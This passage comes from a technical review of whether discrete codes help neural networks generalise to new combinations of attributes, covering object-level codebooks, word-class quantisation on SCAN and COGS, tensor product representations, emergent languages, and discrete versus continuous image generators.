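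### Codes for objects instead of patches

A VQ-VAE normally gives each patch of a picture its own code. A patch might contain half of a blue circle and some background, so a code need not correspond to an object, let alone to a colour. *Neural Language of Thought Models* (Wu, Lee and Ahn, 2024) describes a network, NLoTM, that divides the picture into objects before rounding anything. It uses slot attention, a method that sorts the parts of a picture into a fixed number of slots, ideally one for each object. The network then cuts each slot into heads and rounds each head with its own codebook.

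All the objects share these codebooks, so the third head of every object takes its code from the same list. The network also uses separate weights to update each head. Both choices encourage a head to specialise in the same attribute for every object, even though the training doesn't specify which attribute.

Wu and colleagues tested the codes by freezing the trained network and training a second network to use them. In the first test, each picture contains four objects, and the second network has to find the one with a colour or shape that no other object shares. The second network trained on nine shapes and four colours and was tested on the remaining three shapes and three colours. Guessing would find the right object 25% of the time.

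| Input to the second network | New shapes and colours |
|---|---|
| VQ-VAE, code vectors for patches | 55.6% |
| SysBinder, continuous vectors for objects | 67.6% |
| NLoTM, code numbers only | 46.8% |
| NLoTM, code vectors | 99.1% |

SysBinder is the most informative comparison because it also divides objects into heads but does not round them. Two blue objects have slightly different vectors in SysBinder but can have identical ones in NLoTM, so it is easier to check whether colours match in NLoTM. Code vectors also worked much better than code numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest that two codes may both stand for blue, and that only the codes' vectors, not their numbers, can show that they are similar.

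This test holds out whole shapes and colours, not combinations of them. The second network has to apply a learned comparison to new values, so near-perfect accuracy shows that exact codes help the network compare objects, but not that it can recombine attributes.

The other test does hold out combinations. It uses three-dimensional scenes in which every shape, colour and material has a number. The second network must add up the largest number for each property. If a scene contains a matte red cylinder (0, 5 and 4) and a shiny blue sphere (1, 3 and 6), the answer is 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Wu and colleagues chose 50 objects at random and kept those combinations out of the second network's training. With NLoTM's code vectors, the network was 75.9% accurate on familiar combinations and 71.2% accurate on new ones. SysBinder scored 79.6% and 70.1%, and no patch-based version reached 21% on the new combinations.

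Dividing the picture into objects therefore mattered far more here than rounding. Rounding roughly halved the drop in accuracy between familiar and new combinations, from 9.5 to 4.7 points, but partly because accuracy on the familiar ones was lower. The final difference of one point is too small to support a strong conclusion.

In both tests, NLoTM itself had already trained on pictures containing every property value and combination. The results therefore show what a second network can do with the codes, but not whether NLoTM could encode an unfamiliar combination correctly. Ren and colleagues' test was harder in this respect because their whole network trained without the held-out combinations. Wu and colleagues illustrate how the heads specialise but rely on task accuracy instead of a disentanglement score.

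NLoTM can also generate pictures by predicting codes object by object. Wu and colleagues checked 128 generated pictures by hand to see whether exactly one object had a unique property, as in the training pictures. With four objects on a textured background, 42% of NLoTM's pictures were correct, compared with 30% for the better patch-based generator. With three objects and no background, both scored about 75%. This check measures how well the generators learned this rule, but not whether they could produce combinations missing from the dataset.

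### Mixing the codes of two photographs

The studies described so far use simple scenes with known attributes. Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025), in *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, applied discrete codes to ImageNet, a collection of photographs with no complete list of attributes. They started with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels to give matching outputs for different views of the same photograph. They added simplicial embeddings, which divide the encoder's output into groups, and trained the result further on ImageNet. They then took the highest-scoring symbol in each group. The main version describes a photograph with 512 symbols, each from a vocabulary of 256.

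The encoder therefore learns its codes without reconstructing anything, and it needs no straight-through estimator because the hard choice comes after training. The choice discards little of the information needed to recognise objects. A simple classifier identified the ImageNet category correctly 84.8% of the time from the codes and 85.9% from DINOv2's continuous vectors. A separate image generator then learns to produce a photograph from its code.

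To combine two photographs, Lavoie and colleagues chose each of the 512 symbols at random from one photograph or the other. When they combined a photograph of a komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, with one of a plate of carbonara, the generator produced varied pictures of dogs with fur like pasta. When they instead averaged the two photographs' continuous vectors, the pictures were less varied or contained no dog.

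The Vendi score measures variety by estimating how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains. Over ten random pairs of photographs, mixed codes scored 13.2, averaged DINOv2 vectors scored 9.6, and the averaged vectors of another method scored 4.2. The comparison is not quite even, because mixing symbols at random can give a different code every time, while two vectors have only one average. Some of the variety therefore comes from the way of mixing. A closer control would pick each number in the continuous vector at random from one of the two photographs' vectors. The Vendi score also does not measure whether a picture contains the intended attributes of both originals.

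In a separate experiment, Lavoie and colleagues used a language model to turn each written description into a code. To judge whether a picture generated from a code was novel, they looked at the ImageNet photographs most similar to it according to DINOv2. They found no real match for "a teapot on a mountain", although ImageNet contains both teapots and mountains. For "a painting of a flower", the nearest photographs showed flowers painted on objects such as plates.

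This is reasonable evidence that the image generator can draw scenes missing from its own training set. But the language model had learned to write codes from nine million captioned pictures from the web, which could well have included teapots on mountains and paintings of flowers, so the system as a whole may have learned from such scenes. The experiment also has no fixed set of held-out combinations and no accuracy score, and Lavoie and colleagues did not test whether any of the 512 symbols represents a single attribute.

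### Do the encoder and decoder use the same code?

Mixing codes works only if a symbol has the same meaning for the decoder as for the encoder. Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, proved that good reconstruction does not guarantee this. The proof concerns variational autoencoders whose continuous latent vectors are sorted into numbered codes afterwards. One rule uses the encoder to determine which code a latent vector is meant to carry, and another uses the decoder's output to determine which code the decoder treats it as.

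The latent space can be drawn as a grid of three rows and three columns, where the encoder's rule uses the row number and the decoder's rule uses the column number. One network places its training pictures in the cells (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the two rules always agree. Another uses (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), so the rules never agree. Both decoders can return the right picture from every occupied cell. Hayashi built the two networks to match on every standard training measure, including how often each code occurs, and to generate the same distribution of pictures. A table that counts each pair of row and column numbers would reveal the difference, and in this case renumbering the codes would make the second network's rules agree.

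Real networks can fall between these extremes. In variational autoencoders that Hayashi trained on handwritten digits, the two rules agreed for 77.0% of latent vectors from encoded pictures. Agreement fell to 52.5% when the networks generated new digits from random latent vectors. Random latent vectors and new combinations of attributes both take the decoder away from the vectors it received in training, although they are not the same.

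In a VQ-VAE, the decoder receives the same code that the encoder chose, but it may not draw the attribute that the code represents in the encoder. For example, the code for blue might reliably produce blue squares but produce a purple circle when it is first combined with the code for circle. One way to check for this is to encode the generated image again and count how many of its codes match those the decoder received.

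## Codes for word classes and symbolic roles

Text already consists of separate symbols, whereas an image has to pass through an encoder before a network has anything like them. Quantising words instead serves to group them by class. If "walk" and "jump" share a code, the code shows that the word is a verb but not which one, so a network that relies on the code can treat the two words alike.

### A verb seen only by itself

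SCAN is a set of simple commands paired with the actions that carry them out, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a SCAN test in which a network trains on every command without "jump", plus the one-word command "jump". The network must then interpret longer commands that contain "jump", such as "jump twice".

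In *Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings*, Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2024) found that an ordinary Transformer got 3.7% of these right. When they expanded the training data from 4 verbs to 84, the same network got them all right. Its attention weights for "walk around left" and "jump around left" differed with 4 verbs but were almost identical with 84. The SQ-Transformer ("structurally quantised") is an attempt to get the same behaviour without the extra data.

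### Finding the word classes

The SQ-Transformer first sorts words into classes by replacing each word's embedding with the nearest code. On SCAN it has six codes for the words of the commands. Plain vector quantisation might group words for any reason, so Jiang and colleagues add an objective that favours grammatical classes and call the result structure-oriented vector quantisation. Training tries to maximise

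H(Z) − H(q, p)

The second term, a cross-entropy, measures how badly a separate small network predicts a word's class from the classes of the words around it. The first term, the entropy of the classes, is largest when they are equally common. Without it, putting every word in one class would give the best possible score, because that class could be predicted perfectly. With it, that solution scores 0, whereas six equally common and perfectly predictable classes score ln 6, or about 1.79.

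Predicting from the classes of neighbouring words, rather than the words themselves, helps to group words that appear near different words. For example, "police" may appear near "arrested" and "thief", and "professor" near "appraised" and "student". "Arrested" and "appraised" can share a class, as can "thief" and "student".

"Jump" is hard to group with "walk" because the only context they share is the one-word command. The grouping worked only if the training data repeated these commands often. With one or ten copies of each one-word command, the network got less than 5% of the test commands right. With 100 copies it got 79% right, and with 1,000 it got them all right. The codebook also had to be small, because with twelve classes instead of six, "jump" ended up in a class of its own.

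### Attention that depends on the class

Attention computes a weighted sum of messages, which are vectors called values. Each message's weight depends on how well the receiving position's query vector matches the sending position's key vector. The systematic attention layer computes queries and keys from the codes but values from the word embeddings.

Take the commands "walk twice" and "jump thrice", which have the same structure but no words in common. Suppose that the verbs share one code and the counting words another. Suppose also that the counting word's query scores 2 against the verb's key and 0 against its own. The softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the position of the counting word receives:

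- in "walk twice", 0.88 × value of "walk" + 0.12 × value of "twice"
- in "jump thrice", 0.88 × value of "jump" + 0.12 × value of "thrice"

The attention weights are identical because the codes are identical, but the values still encode which action to repeat and how often. In an ordinary Transformer, the score between "thrice" and "jump" depends on the words themselves, and no training command contains both. If that score were −1, the weight on "jump" would be only 0.27.

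The codes here restrict where information flows but not its content, because the word embeddings bypass them. Jiang and colleagues kept ordinary attention from the decoder to the command, since attention based on codes made the SCAN results worse there.

The systematic layer has more trouble with natural language. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" is the trophy, but if "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase. "Big" and "small" probably share a code, so the systematic layer would give both sentences the same attention weights. The systematically regularised layer instead uses ordinary attention on the words and adds a penalty for the squared distance between its output and the output it would produce from the codes alone. Sentences with the same structure then get similar weights, but the network can vary them when individual words matter.

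### What the classes contributed

The main SCAN test used an easier version of the "jump" task, with twice as many verbs as the original. The ordinary Transformer averaged 40.0% accuracy over five runs, and the SQ-Transformer averaged 99.4%. A similar test holds out "around right" from training but includes "right" in other constructions. On that test, the ordinary Transformer scored 69.5% and the SQ-Transformer 99.6%. An earlier recurrent network reached 98.8% on the "jump" test but only 83.2% on "around right".

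Jiang and colleagues also tested translation from English to Chinese with CoGnition, whose test sentences contain new combinations of familiar words and phrases. They scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Removing parts of the method gave these averages:

| Version | SCAN "jump" | CoGnition (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 40.0% | 60.5 |
| Word classes, ordinary attention | 53.8% | 61.1 |
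| Word classes, systematic layer | 99.4% | 59.9 |
| Word classes, regularised layer | 47.4% | 62.4 |
| Plain vector quantisation, better layer for each task | 78.4% | 60.9 |

On SCAN, the classes help little unless they also control attention. The 13.8-point gain from classes alone is smaller than the variation between runs. With plain vector quantisation, the standard deviation was 34 points, so some runs probably found suitable classes and others did not. The large gain therefore requires both the changed attention and the objective that makes the classes reliable. The main benefit of quantisation is that researchers no longer have to assign the classes themselves, as was done in earlier work on SCAN.

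On CoGnition, the strict layer did slightly worse than an ordinary Transformer. The regularised layer reduced the share of sentences with a mistranslated new combination from 29.6% to 18.1%. It also improved translation between English and German or French by 0.7 to 1.4 BLEU points on tests with no marked shift from the training data, so some of the CoGnition gain may come from better translation in general.

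The SQ-Transformer gave almost no gain on COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas, where accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.4%. It did no better than the baseline on sentences with deeper nesting than in training or on phrases in new grammatical positions. Its codes group single words, so nothing encourages the network to treat "the cat" and "the cat beside a car" as interchangeable.

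### Binding fillers to roles

The SQ-Transformer keeps a word's class and its content in separate vectors. A tensor product representation instead combines structure and content in one matrix, in a way that lets a network separate them again. Each item, called a filler, has a vector, and so does each role it can play. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role gives a matrix, and adding the matrices stores several pairs at once:

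T = filler<sub>1</sub> ⊗ role<sub>1</sub> + filler<sub>2</sub> ⊗ role<sub>2</sub> + …

For "John loves the girl", let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). John as subject gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). The girl as object gives rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Their sum has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). "The girl loves John" uses the same four vectors but gives rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the two sentences have different matrices.

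To find the subject, the network multiplies the matrix by an unbinding vector. With (1, 0), the first sentence gives (1, 2), which is exactly the vector for John. If the network produces the slightly wrong vector (0.9, 0.3), the result is (1.8, 2.1), which is 0.9 times the vector for John plus 0.3 times the vector for girl. Retrieval also fails if the role vectors are not linearly independent, for example if subject and object have the same vector.

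The arithmetic works for any filler in any role, including new pairings. But a network has to compute the roles, fillers and unbinding vectors from its input, and it may do this badly for a pairing it has never seen. *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2024) addressed this with a module, AID, in which the components compete for parts of the input. AID improved several networks but did not fully solve a simple recall task with new pairings.

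### Looking up the components

The Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition (D3) layer uses learned entries instead. In *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning*, Park, Kim and Lee (2024) give each type of component a dictionary of key and value vectors. In most of their networks, a role and its unbinding vector share a dictionary because the two have to match.

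For each component, D3 computes a query from the input and finds the keys that match it best, usually the top 8 of 64. A softmax over their scores gives weights w<sub>i</sub>, and the layer adds up the corresponding values v<sub>i</sub>. It then adds a transformed copy of the query:

component = final layer(Σ w<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub> + transformed query)

A familiar symbol in a new pairing should retrieve mostly the same dictionary entries as before. But D3's output mixes several entries in continuous proportions, and the transformed query bypasses the dictionary, so D3 is not a discrete bottleneck. Removing this bypass made the results much worse.

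In the recall task, a network reads 100 pairs of symbols and must then give the second symbol of a pair when shown the first. The first symbols come from two groups of 250, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and the second symbols from two groups of 250, Y<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub>. The training data combines X<sub>1</sub> with Y<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> with Y<sub>2</sub>, while the test data combines X<sub>1</sub> with Y<sub>2</sub>. Fast Weight Memory, a network that stores pairs as tensor products, averaged 44.9% test accuracy over ten runs. Adding D3 raised this to 99.3%.

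Most of the gain came from the layers around the dictionaries. When Park and colleagues removed the dictionaries and kept these layers, accuracy was 89.0%. The layers therefore account for about 44 points of the improvement and the dictionaries for about 10. In the version with longer dictionary entries, the scores were 94.3% with the dictionaries and 91.7% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs.

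The dictionaries seem to matter more for questions about short stories containing words that were missing from training. Fast Weight Memory alone got 2.9% of these answers wrong. Adding D3 reduced the error to 2.0%, but adding D3 without its dictionaries raised it to 3.6%. Adding AID instead reduced it to 1.2%. With another network, TPR-RNN, D3 did better than AID, reducing the error from 8.7% to 3.5%, while AID reduced it to 5.6%.

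D3 also improved the Linear Transformer, which needs less computation than an ordinary Transformer and whose attention works like a tensor product. On Sort-of-CLEVR, the picture questions used to test DVNC, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 82.1% on binary questions and from 56.4% to 68.8% on ternary ones. An ordinary Transformer scored 84.3% and 62.7%, so some of the gain makes up for a weakness of the Linear Transformer. On Wikipedia text, the best version of D3 reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 37.5 to 37.0, and another version slightly increased it.

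### Newer results on the same tests

Networks no longer need explicit word classes to do well on SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes MIRAGE, a system that scored 99.6% after training on random grammars instead of SCAN examples. The grammar-learning Transformer that Willkomm and colleagues tested got 95.2% of its standard benchmark right, but failed on inputs longer than eight tokens. Of the benchmark's 200 grammars, 178 combined rule forms that had also occurred together in training, so the network mostly had to fit new words into familiar structures. It scored 0% when a rule had a form missing from training.

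Larger pretrained models still make errors on these tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen with seven to eight billion parameters, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The best scores after this training were 83.9% on COGS and 23.4% on SCAN commands that require longer outputs than those in training. The COGS score is close to that of the SQ-Transformer, which had no pretraining. Both base models date from 2024, so today's strongest models may do much better.

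Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, rounds word vectors from the pretrained model BERT to a codebook of 32 codes. A small network then combines neighbouring positions over many steps. The model scored 95.2% on COGS, including 100% in all 18 categories that put familiar words in new positions. Unlike the SQ-Transformer, it learned from grammatical labels derived from the correct answers. Wei did not test the model without the codes.

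The same network scored 0% when a phrase such as "beside a car" modified the subject of a sentence, because such phrases had modified only objects in the training data. In *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) kept BERT and the 32 codes but replaced the learned combining steps with hand-written grammar rules. Accuracy on these sentences rose to 92.8%, so the codes had not caused the failure. On SLOG, a harder benchmark related to COGS, overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 75.9%, but accuracy on chains of nested clauses fell from 100% to about 18%.

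Replacing BERT with a stronger model, DeBERTa-v3-large, raised the SLOG score to 90.7%. But the large versions of two other models scored about 70%, compared with 77% and 80% for their smaller versions. Wei attributes the lower scores to a poor fit between the bottleneck and some models' word vectors.

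## Discrete messages between communicating networks

In DVNC and the SQ-Transformer, discrete codes carry only part of the information, and continuous vectors carry the rest. In a sender-receiver game, two networks communicate only through a short string of symbols. The sender receives an input and outputs the string, and the receiver has to reconstruct the input from the string or pick it out from several candidates. The symbols have no meaning at the start of training, so the networks have to develop their own code, which researchers call an emergent language.

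The game tests whether a discrete channel produces a factored code by itself. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) used inputs with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and the receiver had to give the value of every attribute. Two attributes of 100 values each make 10,000 inputs, which two symbols from a vocabulary of 100 could tell apart if each symbol stood for one attribute. But as with the image codes described earlier, the training loss does not favour a language that separates the attributes over one that mixes them.

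Many of these experiments train the sender with Gumbel-softmax, but Chaabouni and colleagues trained theirs by reward. Their sender sampled each symbol from the probabilities it predicted, and training made a message more likely if the receiver did better than usual with it.

### Measuring compositionality

*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a compositional language as one in which the meaning of a combined expression follows from the meanings of its parts. Nobody knows in advance what the parts of an emergent language mean, so researchers rely on statistical measures.

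The usual measure of how compositional the messages are is topographic similarity. For each pair of inputs, researchers count the attributes that differ and the edits needed to turn one message into the other, then correlate the two counts across all pairs. A high score means similar inputs get similar messages.

Chaabouni and colleagues added two more specific measures. Positional disentanglement gives each position j in the message a score:

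(I(s<sub>j</sub>; a<sub>1</sub>) − I(s<sub>j</sub>; a<sub>2</sub>)) / H(s<sub>j</sub>)

Here I(s<sub>j</sub>; a) is how much the symbol in position j reduces uncertainty about attribute a. The attributes a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are the two it is most informative about, and H(s<sub>j</sub>) is the symbol's entropy. The average over positions is 1 if each symbol depends only on a single attribute. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement applies the same calculation to how often each symbol occurs, so order does not matter.

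These measures can disagree. Chaabouni and colleagues wrote three small languages by hand, two of which have the same topographic similarity, 0.75. One of these has a positional disentanglement of 0.79 and a bag-of-symbols disentanglement of 0.13, while the other has values of 0.43 and 1.

### Generalisation without compositional messages

Chaabouni and colleagues held out 10% of the combinations and tested only pairs of networks that had learned the rest almost perfectly. Success on new combinations depended mainly on the number of inputs. With two attributes, accuracy was zero when each had ten values and often nearly perfect when each had 100. The share of possible combinations that the inputs covered also mattered. With the number of inputs fixed at 10,000, raising the number of values per attribute from 100 to 200 cut this share from all to a quarter, and accuracy fell from 92.7% to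 22.8%. Uselis and colleagues likewise found that image classifiers needed training on more of the possible combinations to succeed on new ones.

The compositionality scores hardly predicted accuracy on new combinations. At least one of the three measures correlated significantly with this accuracy in only 4 of 141 settings, which is about what chance would produce. This is weak evidence by itself, because most settings had at most ten runs, so only a very strong correlation would have been significant. The individual languages are more convincing evidence. In one setting, languages with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

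Chaabouni and colleagues analysed one of the more compositional languages, which used three symbols to describe two attributes with 100 values each. They shuffled the symbols in some positions across messages and measured what the receiver could still recover. The receiver recovered the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was useless alone, but combining it with either of the other two resolved the remaining ambiguity and raised accuracy on the other symbol's attribute to 100%. Another language, with a positional score of 0.05, also generalised almost perfectly, although the receiver could not recover either attribute more than 8% of the time from any single symbol.

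Reducing channel capacity did not make the networks develop a factored code. When there were exactly as many possible messages as inputs, the network pairs with 10,000 inputs failed to learn even the training set. For the larger input sets, successful training needed, on average, at least six times as many possible messages as inputs.

The one clear advantage of compositional languages was that new receivers learned them more easily. When Chaabouni and colleagues froze a sender and trained a new receiver, the positional score correlated at 0.87 with how fast the receiver learned and at 0.80 with its accuracy on new combinations. This fits Ren and colleagues' explanation of iterated learning, that consistent codes are easier to imitate. Elberg, del Rio and Petrache (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, combined a discrete channel with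 a form of iterated learning and got higher topographic similarity than earlier discrete methods on Shapes3D and the robot-arm pictures. However, *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) found that topographic similarity and accuracy on held-out inputs can move in opposite directions under iterated learning.

### Was the test too easy?

In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) objected that testing on a random 10% of combinations is too easy, because almost every value has already appeared with most of the others. They repeated the game with one special value that appeared in only three training examples, much like "jump" in SCAN, and tested it in all its other combinations. The networks of Chaabouni and colleagues scored 0%. Networks with a modified attention mechanism, which had done well on SCAN,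 averaged 42%, with large differences between runs. No run with a low score for positional disentanglement or topographic similarity succeeded, but some with high scores failed, so Auersperger and Pecina concluded that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient.

The change of network weakens this conclusion. The original receiver got only 44% of the special combinations right even when the experimenters gave it a perfectly compositional language to learn. Its failure in the game may therefore come from its design rather than the language. The result does show that the random split hides large differences between networks.

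The measures may also be at fault. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that emergent languages are compositional but contain variation, which the usual measures penalise. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and the first symbol gives the colour. If each colour has two symbols, one for the first two shapes and one for the others, the first symbol carries three bits, two about colour and one about shape. Its positional score drops from 1 to 1/3, although a receiver that knows both symbols for each colour can still understand every new combination.

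The same work found that regularity correlates strongly with generalisation early in training, but that the correlation disappears once the language is regular enough to generalise. Chaabouni and colleagues measured their languages only after training had succeeded, when little correlation may have remained. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) also attributes the missing correlation to the topographic similarity measure and concludes that compositional structure does help. But simple synonyms don't obviously explain the language that scored 0.05, because each of its symbols carried about as much information about one attribute as about the other.

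### Reading the message or reading the receiver

In the discrete image network of Xu and colleagues, the encoder acts as the sender and the decoder as the receiver. They compared it with the β-VAE and a variant that penalises dependence between latent numbers. Each network trained on unlabelled pictures of 10% of the combinations. The researchers then froze it and trained a linear predictor on 500 labelled pictures to identify each attribute. On dSprites, the predictors scored as follows on new combinations, where R² is 1 for perfect predictions of a numerical attribute and 0 for guessing its average:

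| Layer | Continuous, category | Continuous, R² | Discrete, category | Discrete, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bottleneck | 84.3% | 0.84 | 90.6% | 0.85 |
| Bottleneck | 71.0% | 0.63 | 38.8% | 0.10 |
| After the bottleneck | 97.9% | 0.74 | 99.9% | 0.98 |

The attributes were hardest to predict from the message itself and easiest to predict from the receiver's interpretation of it. A more flexible predictor raised the message's scores to 54.8% and 0.57, still far below those for the receiver's interpretation. The attributes became easy to extract only after the receiver had combined the symbols.

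The continuous network in this table is a β-VAE with β set to zero, which removes the pressure towards disentanglement. Xu and colleagues used this setting because it generally did best. Increasing β raised the disentanglement scores but made generalisation worse. For the emergent languages, topographic similarity did not correlate strongly with generalisation.

Whether discreteness explains the advantage is less clear. Unlike the continuous networks, the discrete one used recurrent layers around its bottleneck. Generalisation became worse when Xu and colleagues fixed the message length and always took the top-scoring symbol, which makes the network very similar to a VQ-VAE. Ren and colleagues also found that drawing symbols at random mattered. Scores on combinations that the frozen networks had seen in training were almost the same as on new ones, at 99.99% for categories after the discrete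 bottleneck and 98.7% after the continuous one. Leaving combinations out of the earlier training thus lowered both networks' scores very little, so the table mostly measures how easily a predictor can learn the attributes from 500 labels.

### Learning single concepts first

A discrete channel does not reliably produce a factored code, so Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) taught networks individual concepts before combinations of them. Their method, Composition through Decomposition (*CTD*), uses a VQ-VAE codebook with one code for each concept, such as "blue" or "triangle".

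In the first stage, the sender receives 20 inputs that share one concept, for example 20 blue objects. It averages their latent vectors, which tends to cancel their differences, and sends the code nearest to the average. The receiver must find the one blue object among 20 others. In the second stage, the inputs share a whole phrase, such as "blue triangle", and the sender sends the two nearest codes. The test uses phrases that never occur in second-stage training.

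Carmeli and colleagues used five datasets. THING consists of lists of five attributes, and QRC turns the same lists into QR codes, in which changing one attribute alters the whole pattern. SHAPE has coloured shapes in different positions, MNIST has pairs of handwritten digits, and COCO has photographs of everyday objects. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time. Accuracy on new phrases was:

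| Dataset | Concepts | Second stage only | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THING | 50 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| SHAPE | 17 | 26% | 81% | 99% |
| MNIST | 10 | 41% | 89% | 81% |
| COCO | 80 | 63% | not reported | 65% |
| QRC | 50 | 98% | 48% | 95% |

On the first three datasets, the improvement came from learning single concepts, which the networks could often combine without practice. On MNIST, practice in combining them even made results worse. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of minimising the game's loss and the codebook's losses together. Results on COCO improved little, partly because the photographs in the two stages looked so different.

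Carmeli and colleagues also paired each code with one human concept and measured how often the pairing held. With both stages, it held every time on THING and SHAPE, compared with 25% and 47% of the time, respectively, with the second stage alone. The order of the codes carries no meaning, so the almost perfectly compositional language for THING scores 0.98 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement but only 0.05 for positional disentanglement.

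On QRC, by contrast, the networks identified 98% of new phrases without the first stage, but the pairing held only 17% of the time. With both stages the result was much the same, and two phrases that differed only in "ceramic" and "leather" got messages with no code in common. The receiver can succeed by matching details of the pattern, even if neither network represents the concepts. Results for Gumbel-softmax messages on THING were similar, with 99.3% accuracy on new phrases and a pairing that held 23% of the time.

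The codebook results depend on a lot of help from the experimenters, who group the inputs by concept and set the number of codes to the number of concepts and the message length to the phrase length. When the first stage used one input instead of several, the compositionality scores on THING fell almost to chance. Extra codes can also produce synonyms. When Carmeli and colleagues provided 20 codes for the ten digits and used a method that keeps every code in use, first-stage accuracy stayed at 99.9%, but the pairing between codes and digits held only 67% of the time because some digits had several codes.

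### Discrete against continuous messages

None of these experiments changes only whether the messages are discrete. *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (Mihai, Weber and Franzon, 2026) comes closer with a game about the number of dots in a picture. The sender uses either discrete tokens or a sketch made of straight lines, whose positions can vary continuously. Both kinds of message worked well for the numbers one to five. For larger numbers, the token sender usually repeated its message for five, and the sketching sender drew nearly the same sketch for all of them. Neither sender built new messages out of familiar parts. But numbers are a hard case because they vary along one dimension and have no separate attributes to name.

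*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) made the most direct comparison of discrete and continuous messages. The inputs are videos of two identical-looking balls colliding, and the hidden attributes are their mass ratio and their bounciness, with five values each. Four senders each see part of a video and send two symbols from a vocabulary of five. A receiver gets the messages for two videos and decides which video has the higher value of each attribute. Training leaves out 5 of the 25 combinations and regularly replaces the receivers with untrained ones, as in iterated learning. The continuous version replaces each symbol with five numbers between −1 and 1.

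Kaszyński reports that the two versions were comparably accurate on held-out combinations, but gives a figure only for the discrete one (87.4%). To compare the structure of the messages, Kaszyński blanked out parts of them and measured how far the damage was confined to one attribute. This selectivity was 0.807 for discrete messages and 0.722 for continuous ones. Training collapsed in 5 of the 20 continuous runs and in none of the 20 discrete runs. If both versions were equally likely to collapse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time.

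The discrete messages therefore had somewhat more structure, but this did not improve generalisation. The difference in stability may be partly due to the training method, which includes a term that stops the sender from using too few symbols and has no obvious counterpart for continuous messages. The two channels also differ in capacity. Eight symbols from a vocabulary of five allow 390,625 messages, while 40 continuous numbers have no such limit.

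Kaszyński's other experiments, with videos of a ball on a ramp, show that structure and generalisation are related but do not always rise together. Of 80 runs with two senders, 43 produced languages with a positional score above 0.4. These averaged 79.3% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 75.9% for the rest. Networks limited to one symbol from a vocabulary of 25, which allows as many messages but no separate parts, scored 71.2%. Doubling the message length to four symbols raised accuracy to 87.1% but reduced the share of compositional runs from 54% to 35%. When the receivers were not replaced, only 20% of runs were compositional, but accuracy on new combinations was still 77.7%.

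Structure may matter more when another network has to reuse the messages. Kaszyński froze a compositional sender and trained a new receiver to judge whether one ball's bounciness exceeded another's friction, which the sender had never trained for. The receiver was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 87.5% for networks trained from scratch on the new task with single-symbol messages. Blanking out either of the two relevant symbols lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while blanking out the irrelevant ones lowered it by at most 3. Kaszyński did not run this test with continuous messages, so the advantage could come from giving each attribute its own place in the message, which is also possible with continuous messages.

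## When a network must predict discrete tokens

In most of the experiments described so far, codes either helped with new combinations or did little harm. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) found a case where discreteness did serious harm. Image generators that predicted continuous values could usually draw combinations of attributes missing from training, while the one that predicted code numbers mostly could not.

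### From MaskGIT to DiT

The discrete generator is MaskGIT, a Transformer. A VQ-VAE first turns each training picture into a grid of code numbers. During training, some of these codes are hidden, and MaskGIT learns to predict them from the visible ones and from labels such as "blue" and "triangle". Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct code. This objective is categorical, so probability given to a similar but wrong code does not reduce the loss. To draw a new picture, MaskGIT starts with every code hidden and fills in the grid over several rounds, beginning with the codes it is most confident about.

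The continuous generator is DiT (diffusion Transformer). Training adds random noise to a picture's latent vectors, and DiT predicts the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and real noise, so a small error adds little to it. To generate a picture, DiT starts from pure noise and gradually removes it.

MaskGIT and DiT differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues used two other generators as steps between them:

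| Generator | Hides parts of the picture | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | Yes | Code numbers | Categorical |
| GIVT | Yes | Continuous | Likelihood |
| MAR | Yes | Continuous | Diffusion |
| DiT | No | Continuous | Diffusion |

For each hidden part, GIVT outputs a mixture of bell curves over possible vectors, and training raises the likelihood of the true vector under this mixture. MAR also hides parts of the picture but recovers each one by removing noise, as DiT does.

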